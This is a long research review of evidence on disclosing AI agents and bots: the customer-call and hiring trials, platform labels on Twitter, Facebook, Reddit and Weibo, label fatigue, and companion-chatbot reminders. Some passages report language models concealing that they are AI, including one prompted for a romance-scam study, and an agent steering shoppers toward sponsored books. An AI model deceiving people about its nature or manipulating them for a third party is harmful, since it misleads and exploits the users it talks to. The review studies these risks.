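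Applicants may choose an AI interviewer without trusting it more. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a follow-up paper by Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi, who argue that applicants pick the interviewer with whom they expect to look stronger. An employer can then treat the choice as evidence of ability. In their model, weaker applicants do worse when employers use this evidence than when interviewers are assigned at random. Some applicants assigned to the AI refused to speak to it, so the trial also doesn't rule out a penalty for disclosure.

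### Learning it before or after the machine has performed

Luo and colleagues found that late disclosure reduced the loss of sales. One explanation is that people told at the start can judge the machine only by what they expect of machines, while people told later have also seen how it performs. A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose a customer expects a share *m* of a caller's answers to be good and gives that expectation as much weight as *w* answers. After hearing *n* answers, of which *k* were good, the customer's estimate is

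(*wm* + *k*) / (*w* + *n*).

Suppose the customer expects 70 percent of a human's answers to be good and 40 percent of a machine's, and *w* is 4. Before the first answer, identifying the caller as a machine lowers the customer's estimate by 30 points. After six good answers, the estimate is 88 percent for a caller the customer believes is human and 76 percent for one known to be a machine, a gap of 12 points.

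In this model, a customer told at the start who stays for all six answers also reaches 76 percent. The order matters if people leave before they have heard enough answers. A customer who hangs up on anyone they rate below 50 percent would leave before the disclosed machine's first answer, but would stay with the same machine if it disclosed later. This fits the shorter calls after early disclosure. It also explains why disclosure at the start did less lasting harm in the partner game, where selectors had to keep playing and saw the outcome of every round.

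The apparent benefit of late disclosure needs careful interpretation, because telling customers after the sale can hardly lower the purchase rate unless they can cancel. It also leaves them with a false impression during the conversation. In the experiment on CDC health posts, people who learned afterwards that the agency had hidden its use of AI trusted it less than people told at the start. A company that discloses late might keep the sale but lose the customer's trust by the time it next calls.

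Another option is for the machine to answer truthfully when people ask whether it is an AI, which lets them choose when to find out. Current systems don't do this reliably. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) reports that longer instructions, especially detailed descriptions of a character to play, made models less likely to disclose that they were AI. Adding an instruction to always disclose when asked helped an OpenAI model consistently on spoken questions, but in only one setting on typed ones. A model from the voice company Hume improved consistently on typed questions and hardly at all on spoken ones. An opening announcement scripted by the operator, as in the freight trial, does not depend on how the model responds.

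### The task, the stakes and the wording

Whether people prefer to talk to a machine or a human depends partly on what they want from the conversation. *A race to belief* (2025) modelled choices between AI and human informants as evidence that builds up until it favours one of them strongly enough. Evidence built up quickly in favour of the AI for factual questions (a rate of −1.26) and in favour of the human for social questions (0.70). Participants began close to neutral, so their preference came mainly from the kind of question. A disclosure may therefore help an agent that answers factual questions and hurt one that offers sympathy.

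Knowing that an opponent is a machine can also change what people expect it to do. Schneier's *Human Trust of AI Agents* presents the abstract of a laboratory experiment in which people played a guessing game for money against humans and language models. Each player picks a number, and the winner is whoever comes closest to a set fraction of the average. Perfectly rational players would all choose zero. People chose significantly lower numbers against language models, which suggests that they expected these opponents to reason well. In the bargaining experiment, people may likewise have made low offers to an "AI" because they expected it to accept them, not because they disliked it, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

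None of these trials varied only the stakes, so they can't show whether higher stakes make people more cautious. The closest evidence concerns money pledged to people who use AI. In August 2023, the crowdfunding site Kickstarter began requiring creators to explain how their projects use AI. *How to Disclose?* (Wang and Liang, 2026) compared projects that used AI with other projects before and after the rule. Relative to the other projects, the money raised by AI projects fell by 39.8 percent and their number of backers fell by 23.9 percent. Attitudes to AI were changing over the same period, and the researchers identified AI projects by keywords, so the rule may not explain the whole fall.

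Losses were also smaller when creators described their use of AI credibly and in detail, and larger when the AI had done more of the work or the tone was very positive. Wang and Liang then confirmed these patterns in four online experiments. Detailed explanations made creators seem more competent and less likely to be exaggerating what their AI could do, reassurance that an agent's brief "I'm an AI" doesn't give.

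### Gains that depend on people not knowing

The two 2019 experiments suggest a trade-off between transparency and efficiency, but they measured different kinds of efficiency. In the prisoner's dilemma, people who cooperated more with bots also earned more (a correlation of 0.58), so disclosure probably cost the players money. In the sales calls, efficiency meant purchases. Luo argues that chatbots can also benefit customers by making products cheaper. But a loan renewed after a persuasive call may still be a bad deal for the borrower, and the purchase rate doesn't measure that.

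Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues argue that the people who deal with bots should decide whether bots may pass as human, and that these people might accept some deception in return for better results. But nobody can consent to this in a particular conversation, because asking for permission would reveal the bot, so people would have to agree in advance to a general policy. The researchers compare this with orchestras that audition musicians behind a screen. The screen, however, hides information to protect musicians from prejudice, whereas a disguised bot hides it from the person it is trying to influence and protects nobody from unfair treatment.

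The ethicist Brent Mittelstadt told Nature Middle East (2019) that he favoured "a right to know in most situations", or at least wherever an interaction could cause material or psychological harm. Such a right would cover loan sales and probably most conversations in which an agent is used to seek money. It would still allow a trial in which people agreed beforehand that some of their partners might be undisclosed bots.

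Companies could also test whether customers stand by purchases they made without knowing the caller was a machine. After the sale, they could tell these buyers about the machine and offer a free cancellation, then offer the same cancellation to people who had bought from a human. If the first group cancelled much more often, the extra sales from secrecy had depended on customers not knowing.

Criminals can exploit the same advantage. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), researchers studying romance scams had participants exchange messages with a human and with a language model instructed never to reveal it was AI. Participants trusted the model more than the human, and 46 percent complied with its request, significantly more than complied with the human's. After the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of 22 participants correctly identified which one. The sample is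 small, but it shows why generally allowing AI to hide what it is would be risky, since the people talking to it can't tell a harmless use from a scam until it is over.

Telling users that an agent is an AI is not enough to protect them from its persuasion. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 2,012 frequent readers of e-books chose a book from a real catalogue, some with a search page and others with a conversational AI agent. When the researchers let the agent freely persuade users to choose sponsored titles, 61.2 percent did, substantially more than when those titles only appeared among the results. Shoppers using such an agent may well know that they are talking to an AI, but that doesn't tell them whose interests it serves.

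## Labelled accounts: survey tests and evidence from live platforms

The evidence on account labels consists of a few surveys that used mock accounts and a handful of studies on Twitter, Facebook, Reddit and the Chinese network Weibo. Some of it concerns labels for bots, meaning automated accounts of any kind, and some concerns labels for government-controlled news outlets.

### Survey tests of flagged accounts

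*Use of bot and content flags to limit the spread of misinformation* reports an experiment with 299 people in the United States. Flags marking tweets as coming from bots and containing misinformation made participants view those tweets less favorably, and some participants changed their opinions after seeing them. The effect was weaker among people who used social media often or consumed more news. These people are the most likely to encounter bots, so the flags might be less effective on a platform than the average result suggests. Because the experiment combined a process label ("bot") with a harm label ("misinformation"), it is weak evidence for the effect of the word "bot" alone.

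In a larger survey, *A Comparison of Account-Focused and Content-Focused Warnings on User Trust*, Thompson, Koring’ura and colleagues showed 942 American social media users three mock tweets each. In every tweet, an account quoted a true or invented news story. Some tweets had no warning, and some had the warning that Twitter used on doubtful posts. Others had a warning that the account behaved like a bot or misrepresented itself, that it had links to accounts in a disinformation campaign, or that experts had judged it part of one.

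The account warnings lowered the story's perceived accuracy more than Twitter's content warning did (odds ratio 0.78). The warning about bot-like behaviour had the largest effect (0.68), and the other two did not differ significantly from Twitter's. If 40 percent of people rated a story accurate when it had Twitter's content warning, these ratios would mean about 34 percent with an account warning and 31 percent with the bot-like behaviour warning. With no warning, it would be about 53 percent.

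That warning accused the account of trying to influence people by deceptive means, so its effects are weak evidence about a neutral label such as "automated". Thompson and colleagues also did not report separate effects for true and invented stories, so participants may have become warier of everything the account posted without getting better at spotting the invented ones.

Participants were less comfortable with warnings about accounts (56 percent) than with warnings about content (63 percent), the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Forty-one percent distrusted the social media companies themselves. This distrust probably matters more when a platform imposes a label than when an operator chooses to display one.

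### Labels that few people notice

Twitter's real account labels were much less conspicuous than the warnings in these surveys. From August 2020, Twitter tagged the accounts of certain news outlets as "state-affiliated media" in grey text under the account name. Like a label on an AI agent, these tags identified who was behind an account and left people to judge each post, though they had nothing to do with automation.

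In *State media tagging does not affect perceived tweet accuracy*, Betzer, Booth and colleagues (2025) tested state media tags as Twitter displayed them, with 2,555 Americans in May 2022. On a four-point scale, participants rated the accuracy of false tweets from state outlets at 1.92 without a tag and 1.96 with one. The confidence interval for the effect runs from −0.028 to 0.091, so a fall of more than about 0.03 points is unlikely. A fact-check label on the same tweets lowered the rating to 1.73. The tags did not change trust in the outlets either.

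Few participants had taken in the tags. Depending on the version, only 15 to 31 percent correctly reported which kind of label they had seen. Many more remembered the fact-check label, which was larger, blue and directly below the tweet. Betzer and colleagues therefore blame the design of the tags. In an unplanned analysis, they also found that people who trusted state media believed false tweets more when they were tagged.

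Facebook introduced a "state-controlled media" label in June 2020, showing it on outlets' pages and, in the United States, on their posts in the News Feed. It consulted more than 65 experts on the criteria, which covered governments' editorial control as well as their funding (Facebook, 2020). *Countering State-Controlled Media Propaganda Through Labeling* combines two randomised online experiments with data on real engagement before and after Facebook introduced the labels. The labels reduced engagement only if users noticed them and thought badly of the country named. They could reduce engagement with Russian and Chinese pages, but might increase it for pages from countries people like, such as Canada. More people noticed the labels after training.

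The size of these effects probably doesn't carry over to AI agents, because government control is a reason to doubt a news outlet's independence, while automation is no comparable reason to doubt an earthquake alert. But people almost certainly still need to notice a label on an AI agent for it to have an effect.

Twitter dropped its state-media tags in April 2023. Work that Betzer and colleagues cite suggests that state media content then got more views and engagement. If removing the tags caused the rise, they had some effect on a live platform that the survey did not detect. But Twitter was under new ownership by then, and a change in how it recommended these accounts could also explain the rise.

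### Twitter's "Automated" label and who chose it

Twitter, now X, began testing its label for bots in 2021. The label showed a robot icon, the word "automated" and a link to the owner's account. X places the label under the name on the bot's profile and says it may also appear on the bot's posts.

Twitter's *The secret world of good bots* (2021) describes the first users of its label, ten developers who already had a relationship with the company and volunteered to label their 532 bots. About 500 belonged to Andrei Taraschuk, a software engineer in Colorado whose accounts post fine art, some under the names of painters. He didn't want people who followed his Monet bot to mistake it for the painter. Hannah Kolbeck, whose bot reminds people to describe their pictures for users who can't see them, had a similar problem, with people replying to ask whether the bot had a life.

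Twitter expected the label to help these accounts. Its researchers had found that people trusted content more when they knew more about who was sharing it. Oliver Stewart, who led the research, therefore predicted that people would trust bots "a lot more" if a label named the owner and explained why the bot was there.

### Fewer comments but as many likes

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Social Bot Identity Disclosure and User Engagement*, tested what disclosure did to engagement on Twitter. They used the company's #GoodBot policy, under which bots disclosed what they were, as a natural experiment. Their method, called difference-in-differences, is the comparison outlined earlier for Reddit's "App" tag:

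effect = (*D*₁ − *D*₀) − (*N*₁ − *N*₀),

where *D* is average engagement with the disclosing accounts, *N* is average engagement with the others, and the subscripts 0 and 1 mean before and after disclosure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that comments per 1,000 posts fell from 50 to 42 for bots that disclosed and from 50 to 47 for bots that didn't. Something unrelated to disclosure presumably cost both groups 3 comments, so the effect of disclosure is a fall of 5.

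Zhang and colleagues found that disclosure reduced comments but not likes or retweets, and that the drop in comments was larger for more influential bots. They describe commenting as high-effort engagement and liking or retweeting as low-effort. People also usually write a comment to someone, whereas they can like a picture without caring who posted it. Some of the missing comments may have been like the ones Kolbeck's bot received, which people wrote only because they took the bot for a person. If so, the label worked as intended by preventing them.

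A combined engagement count would hide a loss of this kind. Taraschuk's art bots received around 3 million likes and 10,000 comments in September 2021. If a label had halved the comments and left the likes alone, the total would have fallen by less than 0.2 percent. Losing those comments would hardly matter for an art bot, but it would matter a great deal for an agent whose purpose is to talk to people.

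The weak point of the design is that developers decided whether to disclose. Difference-in-differences removes any fixed gap between the groups, such as art bots always getting more likes than other bots, but not a gap that changes for other reasons. A developer might add the label just as they stop writing some of the posts by hand, and comments might fall because the posts have become duller. Self-selection also produced a lopsided first group of volunteers, in which one person ran about 94 percent of the bots, so a single change to that person's software could have looked like an effect of the label. A study of Instagram's label for AI profiles would have the same problem wherever creators choose whether to apply it.

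Twitter was also removing bots that broke its rules, which altered the pool of unlabelled accounts available for comparison, and Elon Musk took over the company in October 2022. Changes that affected all bots equally would cancel out, but a change in how Twitter ranked posts would not if it treated labelled bots differently. The study is a conference paper that nobody appears to have repeated, so on its own its finding about comments would deserve only modest confidence. An experiment on Reddit that did control which account people saw supports the finding.

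### Awards from a bot on Reddit

In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) gave Reddit users awards between April 2025 and January 2026. Each was a badge worth one dollar, attached to a recent, uncontroversial post or comment in one of 12 general-interest communities. Some awards came from an account that looked like an ordinary user, and the rest came from an account that announced "I'm a bot, beep boop" in its profile and in its message to the recipient.

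The message also gave a reason for the award, either praising the recipient's logic, empathy or moral integrity, or explaining that the post had won a lottery. Including a group that received no award, there were nine groups and 2,442 people. Software sent the awards from both kinds of account, so the accounts differed only in how they were presented.

Many recipients sent a private message back, usually to say thank you. They were significantly more likely to write to the apparent human than to the bot, and too few wrote to the bot to compare replies across the four reasons it gave for its awards. The apparent human got fewer replies for a lottery award than for praise of the recipient's logic or morals. Thank-you messages and comments on a bot's tweets are both addressed to the account, and both became rarer when people knew it was automated.

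The awards did not make people post more. People who won the bot's lottery made fewer contributions and wrote fewer words in the next 12 hours than people who received nothing. The researchers had expected the opposite, since a random draw seems a fairer task for a machine than judging someone's empathy.

This backfire could easily be due to chance. The study compared eight kinds of award with no award, and each comparison adds to the risk of a false positive. A standard correction would require a *p*-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if the award had no effect) below 0.05 / 8, or about 0.006. Neither the fall in contributions (*p* = 0.027) nor the fall in words (*p* = 0.009) meets that threshold. Oda and colleagues had planned to correct for multiple comparisons, but reported uncorrected values because the results had surprised them.

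*How Do Peer Awards Motivate Creative Content?* reports an earlier Reddit experiment in which researchers gave anonymous awards to 905 users' posts, and the recipients did then post more often and at greater length. Reddit has since overhauled its award system, and the awards in the newer experiment came with a name and a message, which recipients may have read as an invitation to chat. The awards from the apparent human didn't raise activity either, so the disagreement between the two experiments probably has little to do with bots.

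Only the recipient could see who had given an award, so the experiment can't show how onlookers react to a labelled account. It also used a friendly, slightly comic announcement instead of an official platform label, and the phrase "Beep boop" may have made people think the account was a toy as well as a machine.

### Openly automated accounts on Weibo

Two studies found that people on Weibo engaged more after an openly automated reply. The first concerns CommentRobot, Weibo's own account, which uses a language model to comment on posts. Users can call it by tagging it. According to Gies College of Business' *Platforms launch chatbots to help users ‘socialize’, but do they work?* (2025), it answers about 40 percent of calls, because it may be busy with other users.

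Gao, Zhang and Lysyakov (2025), in *Does Social Bot Help Socialize?*, compared posts that received a comment from the bot with posts that did not. Their main sample was 64,365 posts, each the first in which its author mentioned the bot. In models that compared posts with similar authors and content, posts with a bot comment drew roughly a tenth more likes and a quarter more comments from other people.

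The bot might have replied more often to posts that would have done well anyway. The researchers therefore also used variation in how many other people called the bot within the same minute or so, which affects the chance of a reply but shouldn't affect the quality of a post. These results also suggested that the bot helped, but some estimates implied more than ten times as many comments, which is hard to believe for a single bot reply. The evidence that the bot helped is therefore stronger than the evidence for how much it helped.

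An online experiment had the same result. Participants saw posts with no comment, a comment from a person or a comment from the bot. They were more willing to engage with a post that had either kind of comment than with a post that had none, and the difference between the two kinds was not significant. Their explanations suggest that the bot gave people something to talk about. For example, one participant planned to ask the post's author whether the breakfast the bot had suggested was any good.

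CommentRobot had less effect on the people it answered. Gao and colleagues report that these people did not post more overall, although they wrote more posts involving the bot. Most of them had asked for its attention. The bot also comments on posts uninvited, and *Is AI mingling or bullying me?* (2025) describes a more mixed reception for those comments. Some came across as warm and funny, and others seemed hostile beneath their polite wording. People may comment out of delight or irritation, so a rise in comments does not prove that they trust the bot.

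The second study, *When Influencers Delegate Replies*, examines AI agents that reply on behalf of influencers on Weibo. In 2024 the platform offered some of its top influencers an agent that answers comments from the influencer's own account, with an "AI Agent" tag beside the name. The agent posts its replies without the influencer approving them. The study uses difference-in-differences to compare users who received one of these replies with users who commented but received none. The researchers identified 225 influencers who had switched the agent on in summer 2024 (Levitt 2026, *Do AI replies help influencers engage with their audience?*).

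After an AI reply, people commented on about 0.1 more of the influencer's later posts a day, against a sample average of 0.29. The gain faded after about two weeks. It was larger when the reply was relevant, prompt and in the influencer's usual style. It was also larger for loyal followers, and for influencers who had rarely replied before. Among 91 influencers who adopted the agent in early 2025, the gain was only about 0.02 posts a day. The novelty may have worn off, or the later adopters' followers may have commented less to begin with.

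Most users seem to have understood that AI wrote the replies. In a separate survey of 300 people shown a tagged reply, 83 percent thought that AI had written it with little or no involvement from the influencer. Yang Gao, who co-wrote both Weibo studies, told Levitt that users "still feel the human touch" even though they know that a machine wrote the reply. The agents answered only about 5 percent of comments, and Gao thinks this rarity made a reply feel like a sign of the influencer's attention. AI replies made no significant difference under posts where the influencer had already replied to someone personally, so they may have been a substitute for the influencer's own replies.

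Neither Weibo study measures the effect of a label, because every bot comment came from an openly automated source. In the field data, the alternative to an AI reply was no reply. A fan may well prefer a labelled reply to no reply and still prefer a personal reply to both.

### Why the results differ

The behaviours that these studies counted were aimed at different parties:

| Account | Behaviour counted | Aimed at | Result |
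|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter bots | Comments | The bot | Fewer after disclosure |
| Twitter bots | Likes and retweets | The content | No fall after disclosure |
| Reddit award bot | Private replies | The bot | Fewer than to an apparent human |
| CommentRobot | Likes and comments on the post | Mostly the human author | More than without a bot comment |
| Weibo influencers' agents | Comments on later posts | The influencer | More than without a reply |

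People wrote less to an account once they knew it was a machine, but kept liking its posts and talking to the humans around it. This pattern is a post hoc interpretation of four studies, and their different comparisons account for some of it. The Twitter and Reddit studies compare a disclosed bot with a hidden bot or an apparent human, while the Weibo field studies compare a disclosed bot with no bot at all, which makes a favorable result much easier to get.

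The bot's purpose also matters. Turbovax, a Twitter bot that posted available vaccination appointments in New York, had 160,000 followers who needed appointments and had little reason to chat with it. CommentRobot's comments raised engagement more when they were relevant to the post. The Reddit bot offered either a compliment, which many people think a bot can't mean, or a prize from a lottery that nobody had entered. A label probably does little harm to a bot that supplies information, since people judge it by whether the information is useful. It can do more harm to a bot that offers appreciation or company.

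Some of the labels also identified a responsible person, though the Reddit bot named no one. Twitter's label showed both that the account was automated and who owned it. Disclosing the automation might put commenters off while naming the owner reassures them, and the comparison by Zhang and colleagues can't separate the two effects. On Weibo, the tag appeared beside the name of someone the users already followed, and the gains were largest among loyal followers.

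Naming the person behind an agent may raise or lower trust, depending on what people think of that person. The effect of Facebook's state-media labels, which named the state behind a page, depended on what people thought of that state. Labels with the same wording might therefore have opposite effects for an agent acting for an admired museum and one acting for a disliked company. This bears on the European duty, covered in a later section, to name the person an agent acts for. Naming owners can also expose them. Kolbeck gives the example of a bot that posts every time the New York Times edits a headline or an article. Its developer could face harassment if a label linked them to the bot.

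The results on noticing make these findings harder to interpret. People who read a bot's profile, or receive a message that begins "I'm a bot", know they are dealing with a bot, but people who see its post in a feed, with a small tag or none, may not. Fewer comments on labelled Twitter bots could mean that most readers missed the label and a few changed their behaviour a lot, or that most noticed it and changed a little. An average doesn't show which happened, and a larger label would help much only in the first case.

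### The experiment nobody has run

No field study published by early December 2026 appears to have compared labelled and unlabelled language-model accounts on a social platform. The Weibo studies followed labelled language-model accounts but had no unlabelled version. In *Field Experiments of Social Influence and Contagion with AI-Assisted Bots*, Oda, Tsvetkova and colleagues (2025) announced a plan for a closer test, in which clearly labelled bots and apparent humans would leave comments, awards or donations on Reddit, Wikipedia and the charity site DonorsChoose, with language models writing the messages. The Reddit experiment they later published used fixed sentences instead. They had considered having GPT-4 write a public comment for each award, but dropped the idea because the comments were generic and repetitive and might have annoyed people.

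A platform could run the missing experiment by asking the developers of unlabelled agents to agree to a label, then switching it on at a randomly chosen date for each account, so that developers didn't choose which accounts had a label in a given week. Half of the labels could name the owner and half could read only "automated", to separate the effects of the two parts of Twitter's design. The platform would also need to record how many people saw each label.

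Comments are rare, so the experiment would need many posts. If λ₁ is the average number of comments per post without a label and λ₂ the average with one, and comments arrive independently, the number of posts needed in each group is roughly

*n* = 7.84 (λ₁ + λ₂) / (λ₁ − λ₂)².

Taraschuk's art bots posted nearly 250,000 works a month and received about 10,000 comments, or 0.04 per post. The platform would need about 8,800 labelled posts and 8,800 unlabelled ones to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall of one fifth, to 0.032, at the usual 5 percent significance level. His bots posted that total of 17,600 in a little over two days.

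Real comments arrive in bursts, and posts from the same account resemble each other, so the true number would be higher. Adding more posts from the same bots would help less than adding bots from other developers. With 500 art bots from one owner, even a very precise estimate would mainly describe how people treat art bots.

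## Repeated exposure: noticing, habituation and label fatigue

Almost all the experiments described so far measured people's responses within an hour or so after they first saw a label. Someone who uses a platform every day could see thousands of labels in a year. A common worry is that people will stop responding to them, and the European Commission has raised the similar risk of "banner blindness". Psychologists call the underlying process habituation, in which a response weakens as its trigger is repeated, then recovers at least partly after a break.

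### How a label can lose its effect

A label can fail because people never notice it. Twitter's grey state-media tags probably failed this way, since few survey participants had noticed them. People may also notice a label at first and then stop noticing it, which is habituation. Or they may keep reading it but learn nothing from it, because almost everything has one.

Simple arithmetic shows how label fatigue happens. Suppose a platform labels every AI post and no others. If a share *p* of posts are AI-made, a label raises a reader's estimate that a post is AI-made from *p* to 1, a gain of 1 − *p*. That is 90 percentage points in a feed where 10 percent of posts are AI-made, and 10 points in a feed where 90 percent are. A reader who pays less attention to labels in the second feed is behaving sensibly, and a brighter label wouldn't help. In that feed, a missing label is more informative,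 because it lowers the estimate from 90 percent to zero.

These explanations predict different evidence:

| Evidence | People never see the label | People stop attending to it | The label stops being informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze on the label | Rare from the start | Falls with repetition | Can stay steady |
| Memory of which posts had labels | Poor from the start | Gets worse | Can stay good |
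| A week without labels | No change | Some attention returns | No change |
| A new design | Helps if it is easier to see | Attention returns for a while | No change |
| What the loss depends on | Size and position | Number of exposures | Share of posts with a label |

How well people remember a label is a poor guide to its effect. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot experiment, fewer people correctly recalled the notice about the chatbot's persuasive purpose (79.1 percent) than the plain AI label, but only the purpose notice made the chatbot much less persuasive.

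### Where people look

Eye tracking can show whether people look at a label. Chen, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *See, trust, and interact*, recorded the gaze of 60 students at a high school in Henan, China, in June 2025. Each student saw six replies that AI bots had written to people's posts, then six news posts with AI-made pictures. One group saw no labels, another saw simple ones such as "Image is AI-generated", and the rest saw detailed ones. The detailed labels on the pictures also included a note that the AI had learned from many images and a request to judge carefully.

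On the news posts, students looked longer at the simple label than at the detailed one. They looked at the main parts of a news post for an average of 2.5 seconds without a label, 2.8 with the simple label and 2.3 with the detailed one. On the bot replies, both labels cut viewing time, from 1.7 seconds to 1.3 and 1.2.

The simple label also raised trust in the bots and willingness to interact with them, but lowered trust in the news posts. Every student saw the bot replies before the news posts, so the order could partly explain the difference. The labelled groups had already seen six labels and answered questions about the bots by the time they reached the news.

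Students who spent more time online responded less to the simple label. They probably also knew more about AI, which could explain the difference. Label fatigue could also explain it if they had already seen many labels, but China's labelling rules took effect only in September 2025, after the experiment.

The main weakness is the small sample of 54 valid questionnaires, about 18 per group. Groups that small give an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 0.9 standard deviations or larger. The labels in the larger surveys described earlier mostly had effects between 0.1 and 0.35. Any effect that reaches significance in such a small study is therefore likely to be an overestimate.

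*EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* collected far more data per person, but from only 30 people, with an average age of 26. Each person looked at 240 faces for four seconds each, in a session of about 45 minutes. On AI-made faces, a label increased the number of fixations (brief pauses of the gaze on one spot) by about 4 percent and shortened each one by about 5 percent. Total viewing time barely changed, and labels did not affect how quickly people first looked at a face.

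The researchers counted fixations anywhere in the picture, including the label, so their figures don't show how often people read the label. After every face, participants also had to judge whether AI had made it, so unlike people scrolling a feed, they had a reason to look for clues. The brain recordings are weaker evidence than the study's summary suggests, because the intervals for both effects include zero. The early response to a label was larger by 0.19 microvolts (interval −0.03 to 0.40), and the later response to a wrong label by 0.17 (−0.02 to 0.36).

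Each participant saw about 160 labelled faces, enough to look for a decline in attention to the labels within the session. The researchers compared averages over the whole session instead, but they have published their data, so someone else could check this.

### Security warnings over days and weeks

The strongest evidence on repeated exposure concerns computer security warnings. It applies to AI labels only by analogy, because security warnings usually interrupt people and require a decision, and AI labels, which appear beside posts, do neither.

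Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, scanned the brains of 15 people once a day for five days. Each day, participants saw 40 warnings four times each, mixed with pictures of ordinary software. Half of the warnings always looked the same, and the other half changed in colour, symbol or animation. The average number of fixations per warning fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth, as did activity in visual areas of the brain. Attention fell more slowly for the warnings that changed.

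Attention partly recovered overnight. Within a day, each repeat viewing reduced fixations by about 0.25, for a total loss of about 0.76 over four viewings. About 0.37 returned by the next morning, roughly half of the day's loss. Brain scans showed significant recovery on the earlier days but none on the last. Eye tracking also suggested that recovery weakened during the week, although the overall trend in the scans was not significant.

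Vance and colleagues ran a second experiment on students' own phones to find out whether lost attention changes behaviour. For 15 weekdays, 102 students installed and ranked three apps a day from an app store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told students to reject any app that requested one of four risky permissions, such as deleting their photos, and warned that they could lose course credit if they recommended too many of these apps.

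Students who always saw the same warning design refused 87 percent of risky apps at the start and 55 percent after three weeks. Among those whose warnings kept changing, the rate fell from 87 to 76 percent. Students saw an average of 4.74 warnings a day, or about 71 in total. A regular social media user could see that many AI labels in a few days. Students were more likely to refuse a risky app after a day or more without warnings, though this estimate is imprecise.

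Some of the decline may have been learning rather than habituation. Refusing an app meant finding another one, and students who installed risky apps came to no harm, because the researchers had checked that every app was safe. But changing a warning's colour or animation gives no new information about risk, so the 21-point gap between the groups at the end is good evidence of habituation. The 11-point fall among students with changing warnings could be due to either learning or habituation.

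People habituate to warnings almost as readily as to other messages. In *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*, Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020) scanned 22 people while they saw security warnings and ordinary software screens six times each. Brain responses kept falling over all six viewings, and in most regions they fell at a similar rate for both kinds of image. New images still drew a stronger response than the repeated ones, so tiredness doesn't explain the decline.

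Habituation can also spread from one kind of notice to another. In the three experiments in *The Fog of Warnings*, people who had grown used to ordinary notifications also responded less to security warnings. The effect was smaller when the warnings looked different or required a different response. A platform that put similar grey tags on adverts, AI cartoons and dangerous deepfakes could therefore train people to ignore all three. This is a reason to make harm labels look different from process labels.

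These effects would probably differ in size for AI labels. People have less reason to look at a label that asks for no decision, so attention could fade faster. On the other hand, heeding an AI label takes no extra work, unlike heeding a phone warning. Changing a label's design also has a drawback, because people learn what a symbol means by seeing it in the same form.

Declining attention to labels matters less for accounts that people already know. A follower who learned months ago that a Monet account is a bot loses nothing by ignoring its label. But someone who gets a reply or a sales offer from an unfamiliar agent hasn't yet learned what it is, so ignoring the label matters more.

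### Reminders in long conversations with AI

Laws in New York and California require regular reminders during long conversations, even after the user has seen a disclosure. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) notes that California's law calls for periodic notices that a companion chatbot is "artificially generated and not human". Lawmakers reason that people who remember that a chatbot feels nothing will be less likely to depend on it.

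Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study public health and media, dispute this in a February 2026 opinion paper, summarised in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. They argue that people in relationships with chatbots already know their companion isn't human and become attached anyway. Many people confide in a chatbot because they expect a machine not to judge or tease them, and confiding deepens attachment. Reminding them that it's a machine could therefore strengthen the attachment the reminder is supposed to weaken.

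They also argue that reminders can hurt. Some users draw comfort from a chatbot and are sad that it isn't human, so a notice could make an isolated person feel more alone. At the extreme, they fear that a reminder could encourage suicidal thoughts, because a user might want to leave this reality to join the chatbot. They point to a young person who expressed such a wish in a final message before dying by suicide. They don't oppose all reminders, which they expect to do less harm in less emotional conversations.

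Defenders of the laws could reply that some companion users, like those in *RealityTest*, become less sure over time that they are talking to software, so a reminder would give them information they had lost. The evidence that reminders cause harm is also indirect, because studies of attached or sad users don't show what a reminder does to them. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo themselves call for that research. Campos-Castillo's university lists how reminders affect emotional dependence and how best to word them among the open questions (Michigan State University, 2026).

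*CompanionSim* (2026) suggests that disclaimers may affect the wrong kind of trust. Americans in the study rated companion chatbots as less likable, and had less cognitive trust in them (roughly, confidence in their competence), when the chatbots mentioned being AI. The study did not report a drop in affective (emotional) trust, which is closer to what the laws are meant to limit. Ratings by research participants may not predict how someone would feel after months with a companion.

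Notices that respond to what a chatbot has just written might lose their effect more slowly than a fixed reminder, since they appear only when there is something to flag. *Safety Nudges* (2026) tested such warnings in everyday conversations. The warnings made risks more visible but did not consistently reduce trust or lead people to check more answers. Participants sometimes liked the flattering or humanlike language that the warnings flagged, so even a relevant warning could come to annoy them.

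None of these studies varied how often a reminder appeared. A trial could randomly assign users of AI companions to no reminders, reminders at fixed intervals, or reminders that pause during emotional conversations. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) showed that such a trial is feasible. It followed 981 people for four weeks and measured loneliness, contact with other people and emotional dependence, but it varied the type of conversation rather than reminders. A trial of reminders would probably have to exclude people at risk of suicide, so it couldn't test the most serious part of the argument.

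### The missing study of AI labels over several weeks

There are more claims about label fatigue from AI labels than measurements of it. No published study appears to have followed the same people's responses to AI labels for several weeks. Höltervennhoff and colleagues showed each person 24 posts in a single survey, and Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt describe the design of *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* as "static, one-shot". Field data from Twitter cover real use and include reactions to accounts, but not how many labels each reader had seen.

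The little evidence on repeated exposure doesn't show the effect of labels fading. In the bargaining game, the penalty for the "AI" label did not clearly shrink over ten rounds. But the game took only one sitting, and the label mattered in every round because players were dividing money with the labeled opponent.

Kirwan and colleagues note that security researchers have often inferred habituation from the fact that people ignored a warning, without measuring attention. The same mistake is easy to make with AI labels, because users who ignore a label after a year may never have seen it, or may have decided that it isn't useful.

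A better test would run for six weeks in a working feed. One group would see no labels, a second would see a label that never changed, and a third would see a label whose design changed every few days. Each week, participants would rate some posts and say which had carried a label. The test should include unlabelled posts, because people sometimes remember labels they never saw. A smaller group could wear eye trackers. Switching the labels off for a week would show whether attention recovers.

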